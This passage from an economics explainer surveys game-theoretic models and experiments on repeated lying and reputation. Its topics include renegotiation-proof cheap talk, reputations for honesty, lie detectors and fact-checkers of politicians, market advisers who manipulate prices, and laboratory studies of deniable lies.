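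### Disbelief that both sides would rather end

So far, each receiver has dealt with the sender only once. If the same person hears her every time, he also has future dealings to consider. If both are patient and the truth eventually comes out, almost any outcome can last in equilibrium, as long as it gives each of them more than the lowest payoff the other could force on them. Game theorists call this the folk theorem.

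Complete honesty is one possible outcome, and the best one for the receiver. The receiver supports it by threatening to ignore the sender for good after a single lie, as the buyer does under the break-even rule. Kivinen and Kuzmics (2025), in *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk*, connect this threat with the saying "Fool me once, shame on you."

But here too, both sides would rather start again than keep this up. Kivinen and Kuzmics give the example of a parent who has caught a child lying. The parent will probably relent, and the child may well know it.

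They therefore apply a stricter test, weak renegotiation-proofness, which Farrell and Maskin introduced in 1989. An arrangement fails the test if it can lead the two parties to a point where both would prefer to move to another point in the same arrangement. Permanent disbelief after a lie fails because both parties would rather go back to the beginning than continue the punishment.

Kivinen and Kuzmics prove that no arrangement that passes gives the receiver close to his best payoff. The receiver must not lose by punishing the sender, or both sides would want to stop the punishment. If he already gets his best possible payoff, he must keep getting it while he punishes. In the games they study, he has exactly one best action in each state, so he would have to keep taking those actions, and the punishment would not hurt the sender.

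A lasting arrangement has to give the sender something extra that the receiver can take away. Suppose 30% of public projects are good. An official, the sender, knows which ones they are but wants the minister, the receiver, to approve every project. She gains 1 from each approval. He gains 1 from approving a good project and loses 1 from approving a bad one. If she were honest and he approved only good projects, she and the minister would each earn 0.3 per project on average.

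Now suppose that she reports honestly and he also approves a quarter of the projects she calls bad. She earns 0.475 and he earns 0.125. If she lies, he punishes her for a time by rejecting every project she calls bad and approving only 45% of those she calls good. This hurts her, because she can't earn more than 0.45 even by calling everything good. If she is honest during the punishment, he earns 0.135, slightly more than before, so he has no reason to end it early.

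The minister gives up a lot to keep her honest. With these numbers, no arrangement that passes the test gives him more than about 0.14, less than half of what he would get if he could count on the truth without giving anything up for it.

The two could also reach a compromise in which she tells some lies. She would call all the good projects and a quarter of the bad ones good, and he would approve whatever she called good. He would knowingly accept this because her advice would still be worth having. A lie can therefore benefit the liar in a long relationship if the receiver has, in effect, agreed to tolerate it.

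### A reputation for keeping one's word

Receivers in these examples know what the sender wants and that she will lie if it pays. In practice, they may think she could be an honest type, which gives her a reason to build a reputation.

In *A Reputation for Honesty*, Fudenberg, Gao and Pei (2020) study a firm that announces what it will do before each new customer decides whether to trust it. An honest firm always does what it announced, and an opportunistic one does whatever pays. Future customers can see whether the firm kept its word.

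Suppose high quality is cheap to provide in 80% of months and expensive in the rest. A firm that provides it to a trusting customer earns 1 in a cheap month and loses 1 in an expensive one. If the firm has a reputation for always providing high quality, it earns 0.6 a month on average, because it has to provide high quality even in expensive months. If it has a reputation for honesty instead, it can announce low quality in those months, lose the sale and earn nothing, so it averages 0.8.

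Whether the firm can acquire this reputation depends on how customers interpret its announcement. If they believe that only an opportunist would promise high quality, both honest and opportunistic firms do better to announce low quality every month. Nobody buys, and since no firm ever promises high quality, customers never find out that their belief was wrong. Both types of firm earn nothing, however patient they are.

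This trap disappears if circumstances occasionally leave the firm no choice about quality, for example because a contractor is ill and can't do good work, or because an inspector is coming and bad work would mean a fine. An honest firm then has to make every possible announcement from time to time, so a promise of high quality can't prove that the firm is dishonest.

In the example, customers refuse to buy only if they think the firm more likely than not to break its promise. If it keeps the promise anyway, Bayes' rule more than doubles the probability that it is honest. A probability of 5% can double only four times before it reaches 80%. The next promise may lower the firm's reputation again, but Fudenberg and colleagues show that these losses are limited and that customers can't go on distrusting an honest firm for long. A patient firm is therefore guaranteed nearly 0.8 a month in every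 equilibrium, even if it is opportunistic, because it can always behave as an honest firm would.

This result concerns promises about the firm's own conduct. The authors extend it to a seller who first chooses how much effort to put in and then reports the product's quality, as long as effort does not fully determine quality.

### Passing for someone more scrupulous

An opportunist can do better than imitate a perfectly honest sender. Pei (2023), in *Repeated communication with private lying costs*, returns to the prosecutor's problem and supposes that lying troubles the prosecutor to a degree the judges don't know. Her aversion to telling a lie is between 0 and 1, on a scale where a conviction is worth 1. Even the most scrupulous prosecutor in this range would lie if a judge believed whatever she said.

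If the judges knew how strong the prosecutor's scruples were, she could again earn no more than 0.3 a trial. But if they don't know, a prosecutor with few scruples can pass for one with more. Judges have better reason to trust a scrupulous prosecutor, and since a lie is worth less to her, a milder punishment is enough to keep her from always lying. An opportunist who passes for her faces the same mild punishment and keeps the whole gain from each lie.

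Pei's earlier draft gives the most that a very patient sender can earn. If p is the share of guilty defendants, c her own cost of lying and C the highest cost that the judges consider possible, it is

p × [1 + (C − c) ÷ (2p + C(1 − 2p))]

For a prosecutor with no scruples, this comes to about 0.49 if C is 0.5 and 0.58 if C is 0.9. As C approaches 1, it rises toward the 0.6 she could earn with a binding policy. For the most scrupulous prosecutor it is 0.3, since there is nobody more scrupulous for her to imitate.

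In the equilibria that Pei constructs, the opportunist builds up her reputation and then exploits it by lying. While the judges are still learning about her, every type lies some of the time, but the most scrupulous type lies least. A single lie therefore damages the opportunist's reputation without destroying it, and she can repair it by telling the truth for a while. She lies with certainty only when the judges are almost convinced that she is the most scrupulous type.

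Pei finds that an opportunistic prosecutor can do worse if the judges think she could be someone who would never lie, when senders can only recommend a verdict. Fairly ethical prosecutors can then do well by imitating the one who never lies. This gives them less reason to tell the occasional lies that helped hide the opportunist's, so hers become easier to recognise. Opportunists avoid this loss if senders can also say at the start what kind of person they are.

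Pei calls his result a proof of concept because it covers one simple game and shows only what a sender may achieve in her best equilibrium. The judges could settle into an equilibrium that is worse for her.

All this assumes that later judges learn who was guilty. If they see only a prosecutor's past statements, one who says "guilty" in 30% of cases may be honest or may be accusing people at random. Luo and Wolitzky (2024), in *Marginal Reputation*, show that a small dislike of lying can help judges tell the difference. For any given number of accusations, a prosecutor who dislikes lying even slightly would rather direct them at the guilty. Judges who know how often she accuses people can then work out whom she accuses. They don't have to check any cases, but they must think it possible that she is committed to directing her accusations this way.

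### Partners and strangers in the laboratory

In *Understanding Dishonest Behavior*, Hu (2022) tested whether people lie less to someone they will meet again. The experiment at the University of Minnesota had 218 pairs of participants and lasted 18 rounds. In each round, the computer rolled a die and showed the result only to the sender, who then reported a number to the receiver. The sender earned $3 plus $1 for each point she reported. The receiver had a 75% chance of winning $4 if the report was true and a 25% chance if it was false. Hu paid everyone for one round, chosen at random by the computer.

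Some senders kept the same receiver throughout, while others met a new one each time. Senders lied in 59% of rounds with new receivers and in 46% with a fixed receiver, a difference of borderline statistical significance. The gap shrank sharply in the last few rounds.

The receivers in these two groups had no way to reward or punish anyone. They only read the report and entered the lottery. Future trade was therefore worth nothing to the senders, although they seemed to be protecting valuable relationships until those relationships were about to end. Under the break-even rule, a sender who cared only about money would have reported a six every time, which is a lie in five rounds out of six. Even the senders who faced strangers lied much less than that.

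Hu suggests that senders cared how they looked to their partners, who might notice a long run of high numbers, or that they felt kinder towards someone they kept meeting. Either motive could make people more honest in long relationships than the threat of lost trade alone would.

In two further groups, the receiver had to answer each report by thanking the sender for being honest or rebuking her for lying. Senders in these groups lied to strangers in 47% of rounds and to fixed partners in 41%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The messages cost senders no money, but the prospect of them seems to have reduced lying even before any arrived. However, among generally honest senders who told the truth, those who were rebuked were about three times as likely to lie afterwards as those who were thanked.

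Receivers were less willing to rebuke a partner than a stranger. They were especially lenient after a suspicious report from a partner who had seemed honest before, apparently hoping she would return the favour by being honest in later rounds.

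## Politicians and fact-checkers

The prosecutor's judges learned the truth after every verdict, but voters often don't. A politician makes far more claims than anyone can investigate, so many false ones go unchallenged. Fact-checkers are journalists who investigate politicians' statements and publish whether they are true, which raises the chance of detection. Under the break-even rule, this should make politicians more honest. Field experiments give this prediction some support, but in theory better detection can also lead a sender to lie more.

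### Letters to state legislators

Nyhan and Reifler (2014), in *The Effect of Fact-checking on Elites*, ran an experiment before the November 2012 election on 1,169 state legislators from nine US states where the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact had a local affiliate. The researchers couldn't randomly choose whom PolitiFact would check, so they varied how aware legislators were of the risk of being fact-checked.

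The researchers sent about a third of the legislators three letters each between August and October. The letters warned that being caught lying can damage a politician's reputation and career. They enclosed two articles in which PolitiFact had given its worst rating, "pants on fire". Another third received letters saying only that the researchers were studying the accuracy of politicians' statements, and the rest received nothing.

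Nyhan and Reifler then looked for public criticism of the legislators' accuracy. They counted PolitiFact ratings of "half true" or worse, and articles or blog posts that questioned a specific claim. The legislators who received the neutral letter did not differ significantly from those who received none, so the researchers combined the two groups.

| | Warned about fact-checking | Not warned |
|---|---|---|
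| Legislators | 392 | 777 |
| Negative PolitiFact rating | 4 (1.0%) | 14 (1.8%) |
| Claim questioned in the media | 1 (0.3%) | 8 (1.0%) |
| Either | 5 (1.3%) | 22 (2.8%) |

The warning seems to have more than halved the risk of criticism, but the evidence is weak. The p-value for the combined measure was 0.028 in a one-sided test, which looks only for a reduction. A simpler one-sided test on the raw counts gave a p-value just under 0.07. Only 27 legislators were criticized, and three more criticized legislators in the warned group would have halved the difference. The difference was not statistically significant for PolitiFact's ratings alone.

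Criticism was rare because hardly anybody checks what state legislators say. Suppose a legislator made ten misleading claims during the campaign and had a 2% chance of being exposed for one of them. Each lie then had about a 0.2% chance of being detected, and under the break-even rule, exposure would deter her only if she stood to lose 500 times what the lie gained her. Perhaps legislators had that much to lose, or the letters made exposure seem more likely than it was. Nyhan and Reifler add that the letters may also have reminded legislators that they ought to tell the truth.

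A later study tried a similar treatment around Donald Trump's first impeachment trial and measured the accuracy of legislators' posts on Twitter. According to a seminar announcement from the University of Macau (2023), the study found limited evidence of any effect.

### Fewer false claims, but no more true ones

The letters did not noticeably reduce how much legislators said. Legislators who were warned appeared in the news about as often as the others and had about as many pages on their websites. But Nyhan and Reifler acknowledge that the warned legislators may have made fewer specific claims, which would have left critics with less to question.

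Mattozzi, Nocito and Sobbrio (2026), in *Fact-Checking Politicians*, ran an experiment in Italy with the fact-checking organisation Pagella Politica. They followed 55 mid-ranking members of parliament for 16 weeks in 2021 and collected all the statements these politicians made through the main news agencies. In each of ten weeks, they randomly chose one member who had made an incorrect statement the week before, and then one of that member's incorrect statements. Pagella Politica published its verdict on the following Monday and tagged the politician on Twitter.

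The ten politicians whom Pagella Politica checked made fewer incorrect statements afterwards, a fall of about a quarter of a standard deviation that lasted up to eight weeks. Some of this fall would probably have happened anyway, since the researchers picked politicians who had just said something false. Politicians who were eligible that week but not picked also improved, but on average by less than half as much.

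The politicians made fewer statements, and a larger share of them were too vague to verify. Fact-checking therefore reduced lies and honest errors, but it did not give voters more accurate information, because the number of correct statements did not rise. A politician who replaces "crime has doubled" with "people no longer feel safe" can leave much the same impression without risking a bad rating.

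Politicians already made few verifiable claims. Across this sample and two others that Mattozzi and colleagues analysed, fact-checkers could check only 2,257 of the politicians' 62,918 statements, and 448 of those were incorrect.

Mattozzi and colleagues also asked why politicians responded. They advertised the fact-checks around the parliament building so that all members would know about them, and they found no change among the party colleagues of the politicians Pagella Politica had checked. Awareness alone therefore doesn't seem to explain the result. Honest mistakes don't explain it well either, because politicians who had received a negative verdict in the previous year responded at least as strongly as the others.

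They favour the explanation that a second exposure harms a politician more than the first, perhaps because voters or party leaders lose patience with repeat offenders. This would give a politician more reason to be careful after one bad rating than before it, unlike an eBay seller, whom the first complaint hurt most.

### Why better detection can mean more lies

Neither experiment shows what would happen if fact-checkers caught a much larger share of lies and everybody knew it. Listeners would then have more reason to believe an unchallenged claim, and a sender could exploit this.

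In *Bayesian Persuasion with Lie Detection*, Min and Ederer (2025) analyse a sender who, like the prosecutor, must follow a policy she set in advance. They add a detector that flags each lie with probability q before the receiver acts and never flags a true statement. Without the detector, the sender's best policy is still to accuse the 30 guilty defendants and 30 innocent ones.

Suppose the detector catches 30% of lies. If the prosecutor kept to her old policy, the detector would flag 9 of her 30 false accusations. That would leave 51 unflagged accusations, of which 30 would be true, so the judge would put the chance of guilt at 59%. He needs only 50%, so she can lie more. She accuses about 43 innocent people, the detector flags 13 of these accusations, and 30 get through, as before.

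To keep the number of undetected lies at 30, she must lie about this share of innocent defendants:

(3/7) ÷ (1 − q)

The prosecutor lies about 43% of innocent defendants when there is no detection, 61% when the chance of detecting a lie, q, is 0.3, and 100% when q is 4/7, or about 0.57. Up to that point, the judge convicts 60 defendants in 100, half of them innocent, and the detector doesn't help him.

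If the detector improves further, the prosecutor can no longer make up for the lost convictions by accusing more innocent people. At q = 0.8, accusing everyone would convict 44 of every 100 defendants, including all 30 who are guilty and the 14 innocent ones whose cases the detector missed.

She can do slightly better by also lying about some of the guilty. If 90 of 300 defendants are guilty, her best policy is to call 40 of the guilty defendants guilty and 50 innocent, and to call 200 of the innocent defendants guilty and 10 innocent.

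Calling a guilty man innocent can help the prosecutor, because if the detector flags the statement as a lie, the judge knows the man is guilty and convicts him. This happens in 40 of the 50 cases where she tells this lie. The other 10 guilty men are mixed with the 10 innocent men she truthfully called innocent, so the judge puts the chance of guilt at one half and convicts all 20. The detector also misses 40 of her 200 false accusations, so only half of the unflagged accusations are true, and the judge convicts everyone they name. In total he convicts 140 of the 300 defendants, or about 47%, and reaches the right verdict in 83% of cases, up from 70%.

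These results depend on the prosecutor being bound by her policy. They also assume that a flag affects only the judge's verdict in that case, so the prosecutor loses nothing later, no matter how many lies the detector catches.

### A prosecutor who can say anything

Politicians can seldom commit to lying at a fixed rate. Min and Ederer therefore also consider a sender whose commitment binds her only some of the time. Their main results still hold if it binds her often enough. If it never does, her messages are cheap talk, and the detector's effect changes.

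An unbound prosecutor would accuse everybody, so without a detector the judge ignores her. Suppose 70 of her 100 accusations are false. A detector that catches 4/7 of her lies flags 40 of them. Half of the remaining 60 accusations are true, which is enough for the judge to convict, so a good detector helps this prosecutor.

With a weaker detector, an unflagged accusation is still more likely to be false than true, so the judge acquits. The prosecutor does best by calling guilty defendants innocent and hoping that the detector flags the lie.

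| Chance of catching a lie | Innocent defendants accused under a binding policy | Convictions under a binding policy | Most convictions without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 43% | 60% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 61% | 60% | 9% |
| 0.57 (4/7) | 100% | 60% | 60% |
| 0.8 | 95% | 47% | 44% |
| 1 | makes no difference | 30% | 30% |

If the prosecutor is not bound, the judge can suffer when the detector improves. Just below 4/7 he is right in about 87% of cases, because he convicts only people whose guilt the detector has revealed. At 4/7 he starts to convict on unflagged accusations, and his accuracy drops to 70%. (This assumes that the two settle on the equilibrium that suits her best.)

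Other economists had already studied lie detection in cheap talk. Min and Ederer report that Dziuda and Salas, in a 2018 working paper, found that detection reduces lying. Cheap-talk games usually have many equilibria, and Dziuda and Salas had to restrict what receivers may believe after unexpected messages to get a single informative one. Balbuzanov, in a 2019 article, asked when complete honesty can be an equilibrium. The sender and the receiver in his model may partly want the same thing, unlike those in Min and Ederer's model, where complete honesty is never an equilibrium.

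### Claims that a detector cannot flag

Mattozzi and colleagues found that Italian politicians became vaguer after a bad verdict from fact-checkers. Min and Ederer show why this can work so well. Suppose the prosecutor may also say "this defendant is either guilty or innocent", which is always true. She says it about all the guilty defendants and three in seven of the innocent, and calls the rest innocent. The judge knows her policy, so when he hears the vague statement he puts the chance of guilt at one half and convicts. She gets her 60 convictions without lying, so even a perfect lie detector would not reduce them.

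She can do as well with precise statements if there are more than two possibilities. A flag proves that a statement is false, but it doesn't always reveal what is true. If a prosecutor accused murderers and some innocent people of manslaughter, a perfect detector would flag all these accusations, but the judge still couldn't tell the murderers from the innocent. Min and Ederer prove that with three or more possibilities, a detector of any quality leaves the sender's best payoff unchanged.

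Senders can still make vague claims when receivers choose what to inspect. Sadakane and Tam (2022), in *Cheap talk and Lie detection*, study a receiver who can pay to inspect a claim made by a sender who wants him to think highly of her. In the receiver's best equilibrium, the best senders make precise, true claims and the worst copy them, so he inspects some of these claims at random. Senders in the middle make a vague claim that he never inspects.

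*Public Persuasion with Endogenous Fact-Checking* (2025) extends the problem to a sender who addresses the public and has other means of influence. As fact-checking becomes easier, the messages that serve her best become less informative. She also turns from persuasion to falsification and, once checking is easy enough, to repression.

### False alarms

Real fact-checkers sometimes criticise true statements. Suppose the detector catches 30% of the bound prosecutor's lies but also flags 5% of her true statements. The judge doesn't convict on a flagged accusation, so on average 1.5 of the 30 guilty defendants go free. Her unflagged accusations stay believable only if 1.5 fewer lies get past the detector too, so convictions fall from 60 to 57. The false alarms hurt her without helping the judge, who is still right in only 70% of cases.

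In a long relationship, false alarms also weaken deterrence. If r is the chance that a true statement sets off an alarm, and the receiver stops trusting the sender after any alarm, lying does not pay if

g ≤ (q − r)δh ÷ (1 − δ(1 − r))

With h = 10, δ = 0.9 and q = 0.6, a detector that never flags true statements deters lies worth up to 54. If it flags 5% of true statements, it deters only lies worth up to about 34. Even an honest sender can then expect to lose her reputation before long, so she has less to protect. Telling the truth also reduces her chance of being flagged by less.

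A detector that catches more lies often raises more false alarms. Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu (2018), in *Modeling and Analysis of Leaky Deception using Signaling Games with Evidence*, study this trade-off in a model without commitment, where the sender always wants the receiver to guess wrong. They were interested in computer security, where defenders may disguise part of a network to mislead attackers. Detectors designed to catch as many lies as possible led to more honesty than detectors designed to avoid false alarms. Receivers did best when missed lies and false alarms were equally likely.

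Pawlick and colleagues also found that deceptive senders sometimes gain from a very accurate detector, as the unbound prosecutor does. However, their players meet only once, so a false alarm does no damage beyond that encounter. Avoiding false alarms matters more when an alarm ends a long relationship.

### What exposure costs

In the field experiments, politicians became more careful when they faced fact-checking, while Min and Ederer's sender, who has nothing to lose after the current case, lies more. Suppose instead that the bound prosecutor loses two later convictions each time a lie is flagged. If a lie is flagged with probability q, a false accusation gains her 1−q convictions on average and loses her 2q, so she keeps lying as long as q is below one third. As detection improves up to that point, the share of innocent defendants she accuses rises from 43% to about 64%. Above one third,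 she stops lying altogether.

The break-even rule needs a small change to cover this case. It assumed that a liar keeps her gain even if the receiver finds her out later. If a flag appears before the receiver acts, she gains only when the detector misses the lie, so lying does not pay if

(1 − q)g ≤ qδh/(1 − δ)

For a lie worth 50 and future trade worth 90, a detection chance of about 0.36 is now enough to deter the lie, compared with 0.56 before. A warning label next to a post can therefore deter more than a verdict published a week later, as long as exposure does the liar lasting harm.

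The rarity of fact-checking also helps to reconcile the theory with the experiments. If the detector catches only 2% of lies, the receiver learns almost nothing from the absence of a flag. The bound prosecutor could then raise her lying rate only from 42.9% to 43.7%. Few voters would believe a state legislator more readily because PolitiFact had not criticised her, so she gains little, and a small chance of serious damage to her career can easily matter more. The incentive to lie more should be stronger on a platform that flags a large share of false posts. Min and Ederer note that their model is closer to such flagging than to traditional fact-checking.

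It is less clear that voters impose a lasting penalty. *Conceptual Replication of Four Key Findings about Factual Corrections and Misinformation* (Coppock, Gross and colleagues, 2022) reports eight experiments run during the last two months of the 2020 US election campaign. Fact-checks made people's beliefs more accurate, and some of the improvement lasted, but the effects on their attitudes were tiny. A politician who worried only about voters might therefore have little reason to stop lying. Mattozzi and colleagues suggest that politicians may also worry about promotion, later jobs in business, or how they see themselves.

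Min and Ederer mention that Trump made more than 20,000 false or misleading claims as president, and that he made them more often as scrutiny increased. One would expect this of a sender who loses little when journalists expose his lies. But the rate could have risen for many other reasons, and a single politician's record isn't enough to tell which explanation is correct.

### Voters who decide whether to check

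Voters can sometimes check a claim themselves, but it takes time and effort. Suppose a voter values making the right decision at 100 and the time and effort of checking at 10. He will check only if he thinks his chance of being wrong is more than 10%. Confident voters won't check, even if their confidence is misplaced.

In *Bayesian Doublespeak*, Cheng and Hsiaw (2023) show how a sender can keep misleading such people. Suppose a commentator receives a long series of reports on whether a policy works, and each report is 75% accurate. An honest commentator passes them on unchanged. A hostile one, who wants her audience to be wrong, reverses them. If about 75% of her messages are favourable, either she is honest and the policy works, or she is hostile and it doesn't. The audience can't tell which, however many messages they hear. Cheng and Hsiaw call it doublespeak when a sender's misleading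 messages could have come from an honest sender in a different state of the world.

When audience members can pay to find out the truth after hearing the messages, some do, but too few to change the sender's incentives, so doublespeak remains possible whenever it was possible without this option. Some people also pay for checks they didn't need, so the audience as a whole may end up worse off.

Concern for reputation has more effect. If the commentator also cares whether her audience thinks she is honest, she would reverse her reports in fewer circumstances and communicate truthfully in more. Sometimes, however, this concern is strong enough to rule out doublespeak but too weak to make a hostile commentator behave like an honest one, which leaves only babbling.

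## Market advisers whose lies look like mistakes

A fact-checker can often establish that a politician's claim was false when she made it. A forecast is harder to judge. If an analyst recommends a share and its price then falls, she may have lied about what she expected, or she may have made an honest mistake.

### An adviser who trades on her own announcements

In *Using Privileged Information To Manipulate Markets* (1989, published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 1992), Benabou and Laroque study company insiders and market gurus who can both make announcements and trade. They extend Sobel's model, in which a sender may be a friend or an enemy, by assuming that the sender's own information is sometimes wrong.

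A simple example shows how each round works:

1. The adviser privately receives a tip about a share that will turn out to be worth either $100 or nothing. The two are equally likely beforehand, so the share costs $50. Her tip is right 80% of the time.
2. She announces "buy" or "sell".
3. Investors adjust the price to what they now expect the share to be worth.
4. She trades at the new price.
5. Everyone learns what the share was worth, and investors revise their opinion of her. The next round concerns a new share.

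An honest adviser always passes on her tip. A manipulator says whatever will earn her the most over time, which in the model depends on her current reputation. For simplicity, suppose she reverses her tip half the time. Her announcements are then right 50% of the time, compared with 80% for an honest adviser.

If her reputation is 50%, investors think an announcement has a 65% chance of being right, so "buy" raises the price to $65 and "sell" lowers it to $35. Suppose the manipulator's tip is bad news. She expects the share to be worth $20 on average, and she can profit by selling borrowed shares now and buying them back once everyone knows their value. If she says nothing, she sells at $50 and expects to make $30 a share. If she truthfully says "sell", the price falls to $35 before she trades, and she expects to make only $15. If she says "buy", she sells at $65 and expects to make $45.

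Telling the truth therefore costs her $15 a share compared with silence, and lying gains her $15. The same is true when her tip is good. Her interests are always opposed to investors' interests, because she profits from the gap between a share's price and its value. Her only reason to tell the truth is that investors will believe her next time.

The example assumes that her trades don't affect the price. According to Gelsomini's *Public Disclosure by ‘Small’ Traders*, Benabou and Laroque defend this assumption by citing earlier results showing that even a large trader can limit how much her orders reveal.

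### How a reputation survives wrong calls

Suppose the adviser makes one call and it proves wrong. An honest adviser is wrong 20% of the time and a manipulator 50%, so by Bayes' rule her reputation falls from 50% to

(0.2 × 0.5) ÷ (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.29

If the call proves right, her reputation rises to 62%. After one right call and one wrong one, in either order, it is 39%.

A longer record is easier to follow using odds, the chance that she is honest divided by the chance that she isn't. Each right call multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.5, or 1.6, and each wrong call multiplies them by 0.2/0.5, or 0.4. Two right calls are enough to offset a wrong one, since 0.4 × 1.6 × 1.6 is 1.024.

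| Record so far | Reputation | Price after "buy" | What a lie earns beyond the truth, per share |
|---|---|---|---|
| One right call | 62% | $68 | $37 |
| No calls | 50% | $65 | $30 |
| One right, one wrong | 39% | $62 | $23 |
| One wrong call | 29% | $59 | $17 |
| Two wrong calls | 14% | $54 | $8 |

The adviser gains less from lying as her reputation falls, because the price responds less to what she says. After two wrong calls, her "buy" moves the price by only $4. She can still profit by trading on her tips, but what she says adds little to that profit.

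No record of this kind can bring her reputation to zero, because an honest adviser could have made the same wrong calls. Benabou and Laroque conclude that noise lets an opportunist manipulate prices repeatedly without anyone ever fully finding her out. In this example she can lie, lose some of her reputation, rebuild it with accurate calls and lie again.

Her lies can also help her reputation by accident. Ten of every 50 tips she reverses were wrong, so in those cases her lie turns out to be good advice. If her reputation starts at 50%, on average a lie lowers it to 35% and the truth raises it to 55%.

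Investors might adopt a stricter policy and ignore any adviser after one wrong call. But an honest adviser would then last only five calls on average, so the policy has the same drawback as a fact-checker's false alarms. In the earlier example, with honest trade worth 10 a month and δ = 0.9, it would deter only lies worth up to about 19, compared with 90 if honest tips were never wrong.

The manipulator's wish to be believed later restrains her somewhat, and this keeps her announcements informative. If she were making her last announcement with a reputation of 50%, she would reverse her tip every time. Investors would expect this, and since an honest adviser is right 80% of the time and such a manipulator 20%, they would learn nothing from an announcement that could equally have come from either.

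### Why a false reputation runs out

The manipulator in this example still loses her reputation in the long run. If half of her calls are right, her reputation is about 10% after ten calls and 1% after twenty. Luck can delay this, since about one manipulator in six will get at least seven of her first ten calls right, which puts her reputation above 50%. Bad luck can also hurt an honest adviser. About one in eight will get six or fewer of the first ten right, which puts her reputation at 30% or lower.

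Even a manipulator who lies less often can't keep up a false reputation forever, as Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson show in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* (2003, published in *Econometrica* in 2004). They study a long-lived player who faces a succession of short-lived ones. She may be an opportunist or a "commitment type" who always behaves in the same way. The short-lived players see only a noisy public signal of what she does.

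The theorem has three conditions. Every signal must be possible whatever she does, so that no single signal proves anything. The signals must also be informative enough that a long record would reveal any fixed pattern of behaviour. The behaviour she imitates must be something an opportunist would not choose in a single encounter. If these conditions hold and she is in fact an opportunist, the probability that the others assign to her being the commitment type goes to zero in every equilibrium.

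The argument is by contradiction. Suppose an opportunist never lost her reputation. Investors would keep seeing her calls without learning that she was an opportunist, which is possible only if she eventually behaved almost exactly like an honest adviser. But if investors expected that of her, a wrong call would barely change their opinion, so she could lie with almost no consequence.

In the example, suppose investors believed that a manipulator lied only once in 100 calls. She would be right 79.4% of the time, so a wrong call would lower her reputation only from 50% to 49.3%. Investors would trust her almost completely, and a lie would earn her nearly $60 a share, while the truth would earn her almost nothing. She would therefore lie more often than investors believed, so their belief could not be part of an equilibrium. Each extra lie would do her little harm, but together they would eventually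 reveal that she was a manipulator.

With perfect monitoring, an opportunistic adviser may never lie, because her first lie would reveal her and end all trust in her. She can therefore keep a reputation for honesty forever. With noise, a lie can look like a mistake, and because she can get away with individual lies, she cannot keep a false reputation forever.

The theorem is consistent with Benabou and Laroque. Their opportunist has some reputation left at any given date, while the theorem concerns what happens to her reputation in the long run. Cripps and colleagues note that in Benabou and Laroque's game, too, she eventually reveals that she is an opportunist, at least in equilibria where behaviour depends only on her current reputation.

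"Eventually" may also be too late to matter to her, since at δ = 0.9 the first twenty rounds account for about 88% of the present value of a steady income. Fudenberg and Levine showed earlier that if there is some initial chance that a player is the commitment type, and she is patient enough, she can expect to earn nearly as much over the whole game as if she could bind herself to that type's behaviour. Cripps and colleagues reconcile the two results by pointing out that Fudenberg and Levine fix her initial reputation and ask what happens as she becomes more patient, whereas the theorem fixes her patience and follows her reputation over the long run. Late investors face different conditions from early ones, and a regulator may care about them even if the adviser doesn't.

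Mathevet, Pearce and Stacchetti (2022), in *Reputation for a Degree of Honesty*, describe this as a race between the sender's patience and how fast she loses her reputation. Their sender is more like the prosecutor than the market adviser, because she always wants the same action and her interests sometimes match the receiver's. Like the opportunist in Pei's model, she lies at every opportunity only when her reputation is very high.

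They also computed which type a sender gains most by imitating. At δ = 0.9 and 0.95, for reputations up to 85%, she did better imitating a type who lies in 20% of bad states than one who lies in 30%. Her record distinguishes the two more clearly if she imitates the more honest type, so each truthful report can raise her reputation faster. A very patient sender does better imitating the type who lies more.

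Real advisers' reputations may last longer than the theorem suggests, because people and firms change. Cripps and colleagues think that a model of lasting reputations should include something that renews doubts about a player's type. For instance, suppose investors think a newsletter has a 5% chance of changing hands before each issue, and that half of new owners are honest. However bad the newsletter's record, investors will start each issue believing there is at least a 2.5% chance that its owner is honest, and a few good calls will then raise that estimate.

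### Lies that one card cannot expose

Benabou and Laroque's adviser can lie only by reversing her tip. Real advisers can usually choose among lies of different sizes, some much easier to expose than others. Tergiman and Villeval (2021), in *The Way People Lie in Markets*, gave people this choice in an experiment in Lyon.

Half of the participants played project managers and half played investors. In each period, a manager saw three cards, each of which had a 50% chance of showing a star, and told an investor how many stars there were. The investor then decided whether to invest 100 tokens. The computer then drew one of the three cards and showed it to both players. An investor who had invested ended up with 300 tokens if the card had a star and 30 if it was blank. One who had not invested kept 100. The manager earned 230 tokens if the investor invested and 30 if not, whatever the card showed.

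Investors never learned how many stars the manager had seen. If she announced three and the card was blank, she had certainly lied. If she announced two, no card could prove her wrong, because a set with two stars also contains a blank. Announcing one star when there were none was equally safe but rarely persuaded anyone to invest.

The experiment lasted 27 periods. Participants knew only that it would last between 20 and 40, which made it harder for them to plan a final lie. In one treatment, with 84 participants, the computer matched each manager with a randomly chosen investor every period. In the other, with 78 participants, managers kept the same investor throughout and could build a reputation with that investor.

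The table shows how often managers who lied at least once told each kind of lie when they had the opportunity.

| Lie | Chance that the card exposes it | Changing investors | Same investor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three stars announced, none seen | 100% | 27.9% | 1.4% |
| Three announced, one seen | 67% | 30.7% | 2.5% |
| Three announced, two seen | 33% | 41.5% | 16.7% |
| Deniable lies | 0% | 52.1% | 46.7% |

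False announcements of all kinds fell from 50.4% to 30.5% of the total when managers kept the same investor. Almost all of the drop was in lies that the card could expose. The small difference in deniable lies could easily be due to chance.

Tergiman and Villeval also describe a strategy they call the Deniable Lie. Managers who followed it told the truth when they saw three stars, and otherwise lied only in ways that the card couldn't expose. Among liars, 8.6% did this with changing investors and 47.4% with a fixed one.

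They conclude that reputation leads people to substitute deniable lies for detectable ones. This fits the change in strategies, but the totals suggest that many of the abandoned lies were replaced by the truth. Managers who saw no stars admitted it 30% of the time to changing investors and 57% of the time to a fixed one. They announced three stars much less often to a fixed investor, but did not announce one or two more often. Some substitution may have come with experience, since deniable lies to fixed investors rose from 36% of opportunities in the first nine periods to 55% in the last nine.

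### What investors punished

Managers had good reason to avoid exposure. An investor who had just caught his regular manager lying invested in the next period only 16% of the time, compared with 63% after a blank card that did not expose a lie. Investors who had just caught a stranger lying invested with the next manager 54% of the time.

This punishment cost investors money. The drawn card showed a star half the time, so an investor who always invested, whatever the manager said, would have got 165 tokens on average, against 100 for keeping his money. If investors had cared only about money and hadn't minded risk, they would have invested every period, and managers would have had no reputation to protect. Investors' anger at liars, or their caution about risk, seems to have given managers a reason to protect their reputations, as the continuation value does in the break-even rule.

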